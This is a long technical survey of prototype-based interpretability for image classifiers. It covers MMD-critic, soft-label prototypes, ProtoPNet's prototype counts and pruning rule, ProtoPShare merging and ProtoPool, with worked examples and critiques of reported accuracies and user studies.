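Any small set of typical cases leaves out the unusual ones, and a reader may not realise that they exist. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) therefore also show cases that the prototypes represent badly, which they call criticisms. Their method, MMD-critic, is named after maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of cases differ.

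MMD-critic needs a similarity k(x, y) that is high when two cases are alike. It chooses a set S of m prototypes from n cases to maximise

J(S) = 2 × (average similarity between a case and a prototype) − (average similarity between two prototypes)

The first average covers all n cases and m prototypes and favours prototypes that resemble much of the dataset. The second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The method adds prototypes greedily, as Bien and Tibshirani's does, and under certain conditions on the similarities it reaches at least 63% of the best possible J. J has no penalty on the number of prototypes, so the user has to choose m.

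To find criticisms, the method calculates for each case x

f(x) = (average similarity of x to all cases) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent cases like x relative to the dataset, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent them. The method looks for cases with large values, positive or negative, and an extra term keeps it from choosing several that are nearly the same. For photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

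Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with four men. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as different kinds of fox, and a new photograph that belonged to one of them. Participants chose the group as quickly and accurately as they could. Each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, and saw all four kinds of display in a balanced order. One display had 100 images per species, and the other three all had the same smaller number.

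| Display | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants did no better with 100 images per species than with a few random ones, and they took longer. They did better with prototypes than with the same number of random images, so the choice of cases seems to matter as well as the number. Adding criticisms raised accuracy further, but participants took about a third longer on each question.

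These numbers are weak evidence, because four people gave only 72 answers after practice, across all four displays. The standard deviation for prototypes alone was 41 percentage points, more than three times the gain from adding criticisms. Slides by Kim and colleagues give the number of participants as three. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a reading group, listed the small number of participants as an open question.

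### Closeness and coverage

A prototype that represents many cases usually cannot closely resemble all of them. In Bien and Tibshirani's method, ε controls this tradeoff. If ε rises from 1.5 to 4.5 on the ten-point line, two prototypes at 3 and 12 cover all ten cases without covering any wrongly, but the prototype at 12 now represents the case at 8, four positions away. The table compares four sets by the distance from each case to the nearest kept case of its own class.

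| Cases kept | How chosen | Classified correctly | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8 | Flores-Velazco and Mount | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 3, 12 | Covering, ε = 4.5, λ = 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 2, 9, 13 | Covering, ε = 1.5, λ = 1.5 | 9 of 10 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 2, 6, 9, 13 | Covering, ε = 1.5, λ = 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first two sets are the same size and equally accurate on the training cases, but the second is much closer to the cases it represents. A reader could not tell which set is the better summary from the number of prototypes or the accuracy.

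Some covering methods let the radius vary, so that one large ball can cover a region that contains only one class. This requires fewer prototypes, but Bien and Tibshirani prefer a fixed radius because such a region may still contain much variety. For example, some people write a 7 with a serif and others do not. One prototype might be enough to classify both kinds of 7, but the reader would see only one kind.

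Averaging does not solve the problem either. When Bien and Tibshirani compared their prototypes with the averages of groups of similar handwritten digits, the averages were blurrier and less varied because each combined digits written by many people.

Recent studies suggest that the best cases for classification may not be the ones people find most typical. *ProtoSSL* (2026) compares prototypes trained directly on electrocardiogram labels with prototypes learned from unlabelled recordings, using 20 test cases with four different labels. The prototypes trained on labels classified the recordings more accurately, but people less often judged them to be good examples of the diagnosis. The prototypes from unlabelled recordings apparently preserved more typical patterns.

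*Alike Parts* (2026) tries to make each case easier to read, rather than only reducing the number of cases, by marking the most important features of each prototype. One version marks about √d of the d features, or 4 out of 16. When feature importance also guided the choice of prototypes, one of the selection methods produced a more varied set. Marking features may help a reader see why two cases match, but it also hides how they differ.

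### More classes than prototypes

All the methods so far need at least one prototype per class. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020), in *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning*, show that a classifier can work with fewer prototypes than classes if each prototype has a soft label, which spreads its membership over several classes. To classify an input, their rule takes the k nearest prototypes, divides each one's label values by its distance from the input, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total.

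Two prototypes can separate three classes if each prototype's label is divided by its distance from the input and the results are added for each class. Put one prototype at position 0 with the label 60% A, 40% B and 0% C, and the other at position 3 with 0% A, 40% B and 60% C. For an input at 0.5, the totals are 1.20 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.24 for C, so the prediction is A. At 1.5, both prototypes are equally far away, and the totals are 0.40, 0.53 and 0.40. B has the highest total because both prototypes contribute to it. The boundaries are at 1 and 2, so each class gets a third of the line between the prototypes.

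Sucholutsky and Schonlau prove that two prototypes can separate any finite number of classes. *One Line To Rule Them All* (2021) notes that this requires the classes to lie roughly along a line, with a prototype at each end. Most datasets are not arranged this way, so the paper looks for groups of classes that are and gives each group its own pair of prototypes. *Learning New Tasks from a Few Examples with Soft-Label Prototypes* (2022) finds the prototype closest to an input, then classifies the input using that prototype and the other one on the same line.

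These explanations use the fewest prototypes possible, but they are hard to read. In the example, no prototype is mainly a B, so no picture shows what a B looks like. The information is in the labels instead of the pictures. With two prototypes for 200 bird species, a reader would need 400 label values and the distance to each prototype to work out a prediction.

The rule can also give surprising answers. It predicts B for an input at −6, even though that input is on the far side of the A prototype from the Bs. The totals are 0.100 for A and 0.111 for B, because the second prototype's 40% for B still counts at that distance. Between 0 and 3, three ordinary prototypes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with one class each, would make the same decisions as the soft-label pair. They would also classify the input at −6 as A, and the reader would see an example of every class.

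## What accuracy is lost with fewer prototypes

A designer can make a part-prototype network smaller by allowing fewer prototypes per class before training, or by training with the usual ten and pruning afterwards. The two approaches have reduced accuracy by very different amounts in bird classification.

### Training with fewer prototypes per class

When the NeurIPS reviewer asked about the number of prototypes per class, Chen and colleagues responded by training ProtoPNet on CUB with VGG16, an older convolutional network, as its base. Accuracy was 72.4% with 5 prototypes per species (1,000 in total), 76.1% with 10 (2,000) and 76.2% with 15 (3,000). The first increase added 3.7 percentage points, and the second added 0.1, which is less than the variation between training runs.

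Two later papers trained ProtoPNet with even fewer prototypes. Peng and colleagues used one per class, and Rymarczyk and colleagues used between two and five, depending on the underlying network. Rymarczyk and colleagues did not report their own results for ten per class without pruning, so the table uses the 2018 results for the same networks.

| Dataset | Underlying network | Prototypes per class | Accuracy | Accuracy with ten |
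|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet-50 | 1 | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| CUB | ResNet-34 | 2 | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| CUB | DenseNet-161 | 3 | 70.8% | 80.1% |
| CUB | VGG16 | 5 | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| CUB | ResNet-152 | 5 | 71.5% | 78.0% |
| CUB | DenseNet-121 | 5 | 46.2% | 80.2% |
| Stanford Cars | ResNet-50 | 1 | 87.7% | 86.1% |

Fewer prototypes always reduced accuracy on CUB, mostly by 4 to 9 points, but models with fewer prototypes did not consistently lose more. The model with one per species lost about as much as one of the models with five. DenseNet-121's 46.2% with five per species looks like the result of a failed training run, since ResNet-34 did far better with only two, and DenseNet-121 reached 78.4% on Stanford Cars with five per class.

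Peng and colleagues may have copied the 79.2% in the first row from the 2018 paper. It is identical to that paper's result for ResNet-34, including the margin of error, although they used ResNet-50. They also report 79.8% for a ten-prototype version trained without projection, so the loss from using a single prototype is probably around 7 points either way.

### Why the curve flattens

Additional prototypes improve accuracy less and less because they repeat one another. Only a limited number of a bird's visible parts distinguish its species, and ProtoPNet's training doesn't prevent several prototypes of one species from representing the same part.

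A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose each prototype gives a noisy measurement of how well a photograph fits a species. Each measurement has a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.3 because some of the prototypes respond to the same wing or head. The variance of the average of m measurements is then

0.3 + 0.7/m

This is 1.00 for one prototype, 0.44 for five, 0.37 for ten and 0.35 for fifteen. It never falls below 0.3, however many prototypes the species has. The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but any positive correlation gives a curve of this shape, with most of the gain coming from the first few prototypes.

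An ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a model at a time) by Peng and colleagues supports the idea that the gain comes from adding up several matches. They kept ten prototypes per class but counted only the best match towards each class's score. This version reached 72.4% on CUB, almost exactly the same as the model with one prototype per class, so having ten prototypes to choose from apparently did not help without combining their matches.

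### Why the loss depends on the task

On Stanford Cars, one prototype per class seems to work better than ten, with 87.7% accuracy against 86.1%. Projection, the step that replaces each prototype with a real training patch, may explain this. The ten-prototype model reached 89.9% on cars without projection, so projection lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. On birds, the drop was only 0.6 points. The theorem of Chen and colleagues allows a larger drop when a class has more prototypes, so the possible drop is smaller with one per class. The single-prototype model was apparently trained with projection, and Peng and colleagues don't report a version without it. Until someone tests one, the result on cars is weak evidence that fewer prototypes are better. It suggests that cars need fewer prototypes than birds do, because even the best ten-prototype model was only 2.2 points ahead.

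One reason could be how much the members of a class differ. During training, ProtoPNet adds a penalty called the cluster cost:

cluster cost = average over training images of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of its class

When a species has ten prototypes, each photograph needs a patch close to only one of them, but with a single prototype, all 30 or so photographs need a patch close to the same vector. That is difficult if males and females have different plumage, or if the bird's head is hidden in some photographs. By contrast, two cars of the same model have the same headlights whatever their colour, though the angle of the photograph still matters.

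The number of classes matters too. Davoodi and colleagues report that TesNet, a prototype network that keeps the prototypes of each class distinct from one another, reached about 88% on a subset of ImageNet with seven prototypes in total, one for each class. Telling seven classes apart is much easier than telling 200 bird species apart, and one typical part may be enough for each. (A later section looks at whether such prototypes are still clear to people.)

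More classes do not always mean that each class needs more prototypes, however. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) tested prototypes for classifying sound recordings. On ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds, using more than one prototype per class raised accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points. Limiting each class to one prototype did less harm on a dataset with 527 classes, where each recording can have several labels. This may be because classes share prototypes in the paper's own method, so one per class gives them 527 to share in the larger dataset but only 50 in ESC-50.

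### When more prototypes make a model worse

A large number of prototypes is not enough to make a model overfit, which means learning peculiarities of its training images that don't recur in new ones. On CUB, accuracy did not fall at 15 prototypes per species, the highest number that Chen and colleagues report, even though there are then only two training photographs for each prototype, which seems few enough to risk overfitting. Test error on handwritten digits kept falling as Bien and Tibshirani added prototypes, even though most of those prototypes represented only themselves.

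Two papers from 2026 did find a decline. One of them, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), trained an image classifier with 1, 3, 5 and 10 prototypes per class on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. Five per class worked best. Carretero and colleagues explain the decline at ten by saying that too many prototypes "can dilute discriminative evidence". With one per class, the classifier was on average only 1.04 points less accurate than the same network without prototypes.

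The way OPAL calculates its scores makes this plausible. Each class has m slots, and the model gives an image the class whose slots its activations match best. A perfect match requires all m slots of the class to respond equally strongly and the slots of other classes not to respond at all. If only r of the m slots respond, all equally, the match is

√(r/m)

where 1 is perfect. Suppose a flower has five parts that distinguish it from other flowers. With five slots, the match can reach 1. With ten slots, it reaches only 0.71 unless the network finds five more parts. The slots also compete for each patch of the image, so ten of them cannot all respond strongly to the same petal. The network must therefore either accept a weaker match or use parts that say little about the class. ProtoPNet has no such requirement, since its scores are simple sums and an unhelpful prototype can have a low weight.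 This may be why its accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

The decline is much steeper in *ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026). *ProtoSemImage* turns a document into an image in which each word is a coloured pixel, then compares it with prototypes that are whole images of the same kind. Accuracy was 34.6% with one prototype per class, 41.5% with two, 22.0% with four and 15.2% with eight. The main task has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run, and the model was already much less accurate than ordinary text classifiers.

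Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki recovered part of the lost accuracy by keeping prototypes of the same class apart. The original training only separated prototypes of different classes, so those of the same class could become nearly identical. This suggests that the loss came more from a problem in training the prototypes than from overfitting. To tell the two causes apart, one also has to check accuracy on the training data. If it stays high while test accuracy falls, the model is overfitting.

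### ProtoPNet's pruning rule

Training alone does not reduce the number of prototypes in ProtoPNet below 2,000. Meinert and colleagues found that the penalty on its last-layer weights had no effect on global size, and that PIP-Net was the only model they tested that reduced its global size. The penalty has no effect because it applies only to the weights that connect a prototype to other species. A prototype can lose all 199 of those connections and still count towards global size through the weight for its own species.

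Chen and colleagues therefore suggest removing some prototypes after training. They had noticed that a prototype's nearest training patches usually come from its own species and show the same thing, such as the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. When the nearest patches come from several species, the prototype usually shows background. The rule works as follows:

1. For each prototype, find the six training patches whose vectors are closest to it.
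2. Count how many of the six come from photographs of the prototype's own species.
3. If there are fewer than three, delete the prototype and its weights.
4. Retrain the last layer with the prototypes that are left.

If five of the six patches nearest to a prototype of a cardinal's head come from cardinals and the sixth comes from a tanager, the rule keeps the prototype. If another cardinal prototype shows a twig, its six nearest patches might come from two cardinals, two sparrows, a wren and a jay, so the rule would delete it.

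The threshold of three is a little less demanding than it sounds, because after projection a prototype is identical to a patch from its own species, and that patch is one of the six. Only two of the other five have to come from the same species. Even so, a prototype showing a twig that appeared equally often with all 200 species would almost never pass, since each of the other five patches would have a 1 in 200 chance of coming from the right species, and the chance of at least two doing so is about 1 in 4,000.

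In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the rule with these settings to three VGG19-based models trained on cropped bird photographs. The first was the standard ProtoPNet. In the second, they pushed each species' prototypes towards those of other species, so that the prototypes lay near the boundary between similar birds. In the third, they pushed the prototypes of different species further apart.

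| Model | Prototypes removed | Accuracy before | After pruning | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ProtoPNet | 666 | 78.2% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Prototypes near the boundary | 409 | 79.7% | 74.7% | 79.4% |
| Prototypes far from the boundary | 701 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.3% |

Pruning a third of the standard model's prototypes lowered its final accuracy by 0.2 points. Training VGG16 with half the usual number from the start lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The comparison is not exact, because the networks differ and the pruned model still had 1,334 prototypes. But it suggests that a designer who wants fewer prototypes should start with a model that has many and prune it.

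### What the recovery means

The original model was using the 666 prototypes, since deleting them lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, to 74.4%. The recovery to 78.0% therefore does not prove that they were useless to the original model.

Part of that temporary loss probably comes from how ProtoPNet adds up its scores. Suppose a photograph shows species A, whose ten prototypes each contribute 2.0 points, while the ten prototypes of the similar species B each contribute 1.8. A wins by 20 to 18. If the rule deletes three of A's prototypes and none of B's, B wins by 18 to 14, although A's remaining prototypes still match better. Retraining can bring A's total back to 20 by raising its weights from 1 to about 1.43. In this example, pruning made the totals incomparable but removed no information about the bird.

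Retraining changes only the last layer's weights, not the underlying network or the remaining prototypes, so those 1,334 prototypes must already have contained nearly all the information needed to reach 78.0%. The 666 removed prototypes were redundant because others could replace them, though some may well have shown important parts of a bird.

The new weights may be harder to read because the pruned model may have more connections between prototypes and classes. Schlinge and colleagues expected pruning to leave a larger share of zero weights because they assumed that background prototypes are connected to many species. Instead, the share fell slightly, from 99.30% to 99.10% on CUB and from 99.35% to 98.78% on Stanford Cars. Despite having fewer prototypes, the bird model went from about 2,800 nonzero weights to about 3,400, and the car model went from about 2,500 to about 4,300. The share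 varied a lot between the pruned models, so the exact increase is uncertain, but a count of prototypes alone would not show it.

### Whether the removed prototypes show background

The rule keeps a prototype if similar patches come mostly from one species, whether or not the prototype shows a bird. Two closely related sparrows may have nearly identical legs, so the rule could delete a good leg prototype. It could also keep a patch of open sea if similar patches appear mostly with one species of albatross.

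Rymarczyk and colleagues looked through the prototypes that the rule deleted and concluded that around 30% of them showed meaningful parts, more than they had expected. Their examples, each with its five closest patches, show parts of birds and cars that a person would recognise. They judged the prototypes themselves, without independent raters, and were arguing for a competing method that merges similar prototypes across classes instead of deleting them. If the share were the same in Wang and colleagues' standard model, about 200 of the 666 deleted prototypes would have shown meaningful parts.

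Wang and colleagues take the opposite view and treat the number of deleted prototypes as a measure of how many show background. They prefer the model with prototypes near the boundary partly because the rule deleted only 409 of its prototypes. But their accuracy figures fit this interpretation badly. Before retraining, that model lost 1.2 points of accuracy per 100 deletions, compared with about 0.6 for the other two. The prototypes deleted from it seem to have mattered more to accuracy, as one would expect if more of them showed real parts that similar species share. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Laysan albatross's head whose closest match from another species is the head of a sooty albatross.

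The results of Schlinge and colleagues give another reason to doubt the rule. In their comparison, it removed only 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes on CUB. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, and an average of 1,262 prototypes were still active on each photograph, down from 1,348. They also measured how much of each prototype's highlighted area lay outside the bird, and found the pruned and unpruned models so similar that they concluded the background prototypes "were not effectively removed".

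On Stanford Cars, the rule removed an average of 174 or 175 of 1,960 prototypes (9%, compared with 5% on CUB), and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.8%. The larger share is odd if the rule mainly removes background prototypes, because cropped car photographs contain very little background and Wang and colleagues rarely saw such prototypes in their own car models. But different cars have similar wheels and windows, so a prototype of an ordinary wheel would probably fail the test.

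These losses are small compared with the variation between runs. On CUB, the standard deviation was 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after, so the loss of 1.1 points could be chance. Accuracy also fell on cars, which makes a real effect more likely. Schlinge and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that prototypes without a clear species still play a significant part in the model's decisions.

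Losing accuracy could even be desirable if the model had been relying on backgrounds. A model that recognises gulls by the water behind them may do well on CUB, where the test photographs come from the same collection, but fail on a gull in a car park. Schlinge and colleagues split the NICO dataset so that the training and test backgrounds differ, which makes it a rough test of this. Pruning did not reduce accuracy there (90.0% before and 90.2% after), but local size also stayed at about 16, so the pruned model may have been nearly the same as the original.

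Pruning seemed to remove some fragile prototypes. When Schlinge and colleagues added noise, blur and small colour changes to photographs from CUB and Stanford Cars, the ranking of prototypes by activation changed slightly less after pruning than before. The predicted classes were no more stable.

The number of deletions also varies with the underlying network. Rymarczyk and colleagues report that the rule could remove at most 30% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, even with stricter settings, and only around 200 with ResNet-34. With DenseNet-161 and a threshold of five instead of three, it removed 600. Wang and colleagues removed 666 from their VGG19 model, slightly more than the reported maximum. The rule cannot reduce a model to 400 prototypes.

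### Other ways to choose what to remove

*Adaptive Prototype-based Interpretable Grading of Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes a network that grades microscope slides of prostate tissue and prunes prototypes by learned relevance instead of by counting neighbours. After the prototypes are trained, they stay fixed while an additional layer learns a relevance score for each one. For each cancer grade, the method takes the patches of a slide that the model is most confident about and averages their relevance scores. It then penalises prototypes that are highly active on slides without that grade.

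This method uses evidence from whole slides, so it depends less on a few neighbouring patches. But like ProtoPNet's rule, it has the weakness of suppressing prototypes that show a real feature of more than one class. A prototype with a low relevance score can still affect the result unless the score is zero, so it should be counted in the model's global size.

People can also choose which prototypes to remove. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes an earlier system, ProtoPDebug, in which users inspect a trained ProtoPNet and mark prototypes to remove or keep, and the network is then retrained to follow their choices. A person can see at once that a patch shows a twig, which an automatic rule can't determine by counting neighbouring patches. But someone first has to look at all 2,000 prototypes, and a smaller model was supposed to save that work. It would be quicker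 to check only the prototypes that the automatic rule would delete. For Wang and colleagues' standard model, that would be 666 patches, or just under two hours' work at ten seconds each. The reviewer could then keep the patches that show meaningful parts.

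## Sharing prototypes between classes

Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow have similar eyes, but each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to a single species, so a trained model can contain a separate eye prototype for each bird. Rymarczyk and colleagues use this pair to introduce ProtoPShare, which merges such duplicates after training. In their later model, ProtoPool, all species share one set of prototypes from the start.

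### Why classes duplicate each other's prototypes

Elhadri and colleagues point out that some parts distinguish a group of classes rather than a single one. A yellow breast separates several warblers from the sparrows, and a model with class-specific prototypes has to store it once for each warbler. The number of prototypes also grows in proportion to the number of classes, so at ten prototypes per class, 1,000 species would need 10,000.

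ProtoPNet's training makes these duplicates hard to find. Besides the cluster cost, which pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own species, it includes a separation cost:

separation cost = −(average over training images of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of another class)

Training minimizes this number by pushing patches away from other species' prototypes. The two sparrows' eyes therefore end up far apart in the latent representation, although they look the same to a person. Rymarczyk and colleagues argue that this also makes predictions unstable.

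### How ProtoPShare merges prototypes

Because training has pushed the duplicates apart, the distance between two prototypes is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. ProtoPShare instead compares their activations on the training images:

similarity of p and q = 1 / Σ (activation of p − activation of q)²

The sum runs over all training images. Suppose there are only four, with these activations:

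| Prototype | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henslow's sparrow, eye | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lincoln's sparrow, eye | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Henslow's sparrow, leg | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

For the two eyes, the squared differences add up to 0.10, so their similarity is 10. For the eye and leg of Henslow's sparrow, they add up to 15.51, which gives a similarity of 0.06. Merging starts from a fully trained ProtoPNet and works as follows:

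1. Compute the similarity of every pair of prototypes (almost two million pairs for 2,000 prototypes).
2. Take the most similar pairs, enough to remove about 5% of the prototypes.
3. In each pair, delete one prototype and add its last-layer weights to those of the other.
4. Retrain the last layer for 25 iterations and leave the rest of the network unchanged.
5. Repeat from the first step until few enough prototypes remain.

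If each eye prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the merged prototype has a weight of 1 for both. An activation of 4 then adds 4 points to each sparrow's score. This still helps tell the two sparrows from a cardinal, but it no longer helps tell them from each other, so other prototypes have to do that. The surviving prototype also keeps its own picture, so the explanation for a Lincoln's sparrow may show the eye of a Henslow's sparrow.

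The formula uses only the highest activation in each image and ignores where it occurs. A prototype for a cardinal's crest and one for its tail may both respond strongly to cardinals and weakly to everything else. They would then count as similar, and merging them would remove one of the two parts from the explanation.

In one model, merging replaced eighteen prototypes from seventeen species with one, which Rymarczyk and colleagues describe as a belly brighter than the wings. In another example, the merged prototype represents a lightly smudged wing and is shared by eight species, including the blue jay and the house sparrow. The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, and a reader who sees only a brown wing could easily misunderstand what the model has matched on a blue jay.

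Merging also roughly shows which classes resemble each other. In the model for Stanford Cars, the Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan.

### What merging costs in accuracy

Built on ResNet-34, ProtoPShare went from 2,000 prototypes to 400 and reached 74.7% accuracy on CUB. The original ProtoPNet reached 79.2% with the same network, so removing 80% of the prototypes lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points. The table compares several ways to arrive at 400. Its last row comes from the paper's 2021 published version, which Rymarczyk (2023) reprints in the doctoral thesis *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Parts for Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Learning*. The other rows come from the 2020 preprint.

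| How the model arrived at 400 prototypes | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Merging, then retraining the last layer | 74.7% |
| Training ProtoPNet with two per species | 72.6% |
| Training with all 400 open to every species | 68.3% |
| Merging, then retraining the prototypes and last layer | 65.9% |
| Merging, then retraining the whole network | 63.6% |
| Pruning ProtoPNet from 2,000 | 57.5% |

The second row is the most useful comparison because a designer who wants 400 prototypes could instead train a ProtoPNet with two per species. Merging beats that model by 2.1 points. The advantage was also 2.1 points for ResNet-152 with 1,000 prototypes, and 5.7 points for DenseNet-161 with 600.

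The published version omits this comparison and instead includes the pruned ProtoPNet, against which merging appears to have a 17-point advantage. The pruned model is a weak baseline because an 80% reduction is far beyond what ProtoPNet's pruning rule normally achieves. With DenseNet-161 and 600 prototypes, the pruned model was only 1.4 points behind the merged one.

The baseline in which all species shared the prototypes from the start also changed between versions. With DenseNet-121, it reached 37.6% in the preprint and 69.9% in the published paper, so merging's lead over it fell from 37 points to 5.

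Sharing does not improve accuracy by itself, since the model that let every species use all 400 prototypes did worse than the one with two per species. The fully shared model also explains little, because it connects every prototype to every species. ProtoPShare's advantage seems to come from starting with many prototypes and merging them gradually. Merging 5% at a time worked better than 10% or 15%, and Rymarczyk and colleagues did not try smaller steps.

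The choice of which pairs to merge matters more once few prototypes are left. Merging random pairs worked surprisingly well even after half of the prototypes were gone. Merging the pairs with the closest vectors was about as good as ProtoPShare's method at first, but accuracy then fell faster. Retraining the last layer can apparently make up for many poor merges in the early steps.

Every network eventually reached a step at which accuracy dropped sharply, so Rymarczyk and colleagues stopped at around 300 prototypes. They report results at 400 prototypes for ResNet-34, but only at 1,000 for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. Because the safe number can't be known in advance, they recommend checking accuracy on separate validation images after each step.

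How far prototypes can be merged depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. The thesis describes a fivefold reduction as possible without a significant loss, whereas the published paper's conclusion mentions a reduction of up to threefold with baseline accuracy preserved. The 4.5-point loss on birds fits the more cautious claim better. On Stanford Cars, however, ResNet-34 with 480 merged prototypes reached 86.4% accuracy, slightly more than the 86.1% of a ProtoPNet with 1,960.

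### A limit on how much merging can change a score

Rymarczyk and colleagues prove a theorem about images that the model classified correctly before merging. Suppose n prototypes of one species merge into prototypes of other species. If each merged pair is close enough together, the correct species' score can fall by at most

n · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

points. The same expression, with n counted for that species, limits how much any other species' score can rise. The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how close the pairs have to be. The formula resembles the one for ProtoPNet's projection step, except that only merged prototypes count.

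With δ = 0.5 and n = 3, the limit is 3 × log 2.25, or 2.43 points. If a rival species has also had three prototypes merged, its score could rise by 2.43, so the prediction is safe only if the correct species leads by at least 4.87 points.

The limit barely changes as the merged prototypes become more alike. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) approaches 2 at both ends of the range and peaks at 2.25 in the middle, so each merge adds between 0.69 (log 2) and 0.81 to the limit. Two identical prototypes can be merged without changing any score, yet the limit for that merge is still at least log 2.

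The proof shows where this slack comes from. Let d be the distance from the deleted prototype to the best-matching patch, and r the same distance for the surviving prototype. The change in score is the logarithm of

(r² + 1)/(d² + 1) × (d² + ε)/(r² + ε)

where ε is the small constant from ProtoPNet's similarity formula. If the prototypes coincide, r equals d, the product is 1 and the change is 0. But the proof limits each fraction separately. For the correct species, it replaces r² in the first numerator with 0, which can nearly halve that fraction even when r and d are equal.

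The limit also becomes large when many prototypes merge. If ProtoPShare had removed its 1,600 prototypes evenly across the species, each species would have lost eight, and a prediction would then need a lead of at least 11 points.

The condition on closeness is a more serious difficulty. With δ = 0.5, the distance between the two prototypes can be at most about 22% of the distance from the deleted prototype to the best-matching patch. A deleted prototype that matched the photograph very well therefore needs an almost identical replacement. ProtoPShare's similarity measure, however, is meant to find prototypes that look alike despite being far apart, and the theorem does not cover such pairs. The theorem also assumes last-layer weights of exactly 1 and 0, and does not account for the retraining that follows each merge.

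### What people judged in the ProtoPShare study

To test the similarity formula, Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time. One pair was highly similar under the formula, and the other had vectors that were close together. Participants saw several patches with yellow boxes for each pair. They chose the pair with the more consistent meaning, such as a white head or a striped wing, or answered that it was impossible to decide.

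Each person answered five questions, which gave 285 answers. Of these, 195 (68%) favoured the pair that ProtoPShare would merge, 61 (21%) favoured the other pair, and 29 (10%) were undecided. The questionnaire had only four versions, and so at most 20 different comparisons, so the result is less certain than it would be with 285 separate comparisons.

The study supports using activations instead of distances to choose which prototypes to merge. But participants were only asked which pair was more consistent, and a pair could be chosen without being very consistent. The study did not test whether people understood a model with 400 prototypes better than one with 2,000, or whether they could predict its decisions. It also did not test prototypes that had been merged with ten or more others, where a shared meaning is hardest to maintain.

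### ProtoPool's common pool

ProtoPShare starts from a complete ProtoPNet and then merges its prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which avoids this first stage by learning the prototypes and their assignment to species at the same time. For CUB, ProtoPool fills ten slots per species from a pool of 202 prototypes.

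A slot starts as a mixture of all 202 prototypes. Each prototype's share starts at about 0.005, and the shares add up to 1. The slot's activation is the average of the prototypes' activations, weighted by these shares. During training, one share grows towards 1 and the others shrink towards 0, until the slot holds a single prototype.

A formula called Gumbel-softmax produces this hardening. If qᵢ is the slot's learned preference for prototype i, then

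share of i = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((qⱼ + ηⱼ)/τ)

where η is random noise and the sum covers the whole pool. The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest preference dominates. Suppose there are three prototypes with preferences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ignore the noise. At τ = 1, the shares are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. At τ = 0.1, they are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and at τ = 0.01, the first prototype has practically everything. ProtoPool lowers τ from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the training data. It also reduces the influence of the noise, which lets a slot try different prototypes early on. For testing, the model rounds each share above 0.5 up to 1 and all others down to 0.

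A species could still fill several slots with the same prototype, so ProtoPool adds a penalty for overlap between a species' slots. The penalty is zero when no two slots hold any of the same prototype. With a ResNet-50 first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, the full model reached 85.5% accuracy on CUB. Accuracy was 82.4% without the penalty, 80.3% with an ordinary softmax instead of Gumbel-softmax, and 65.1% with both changes. On Stanford Cars, making both changes lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.8%.

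ProtoPool also changes how it measures a match. In ProtoPNet, a prototype can have a high activation on a photograph even if every patch resembles it, as plain sky might. ProtoPool's focal similarity subtracts the average from the maximum:

activation = highest similarity of any patch − average similarity of all patches

In an example from the paper, a striped-wing prototype has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, and subtracting the average from the maximum gives a score of 5.58. A sky prototype with the same maximum but an average of 5.00 would score 1.10. The subtraction had almost no effect on accuracy (85.3% without it), so its purpose is to make the heat maps more concentrated. It does not exclude all background, because the heat map for a single conspicuous twig is as concentrated as the one for a wing.

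When ProtoPool projects a prototype onto a real patch, it searches the photographs of every species that uses that prototype, so the patch can come from any of those species.

### What a species' explanation looks like

The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler are both mainly yellow. In an illustration by Rymarczyk and colleagues, they share four prototypes of yellow feathers, and each has three of its own for details of the head and wings. If all weights are 1, the shared prototypes add the same number of points to both species, so only the unshared ones affect which species scores higher. A reader who wants to know why the model predicted one warbler rather than the other can ignore four of the seven prototypes for each species.

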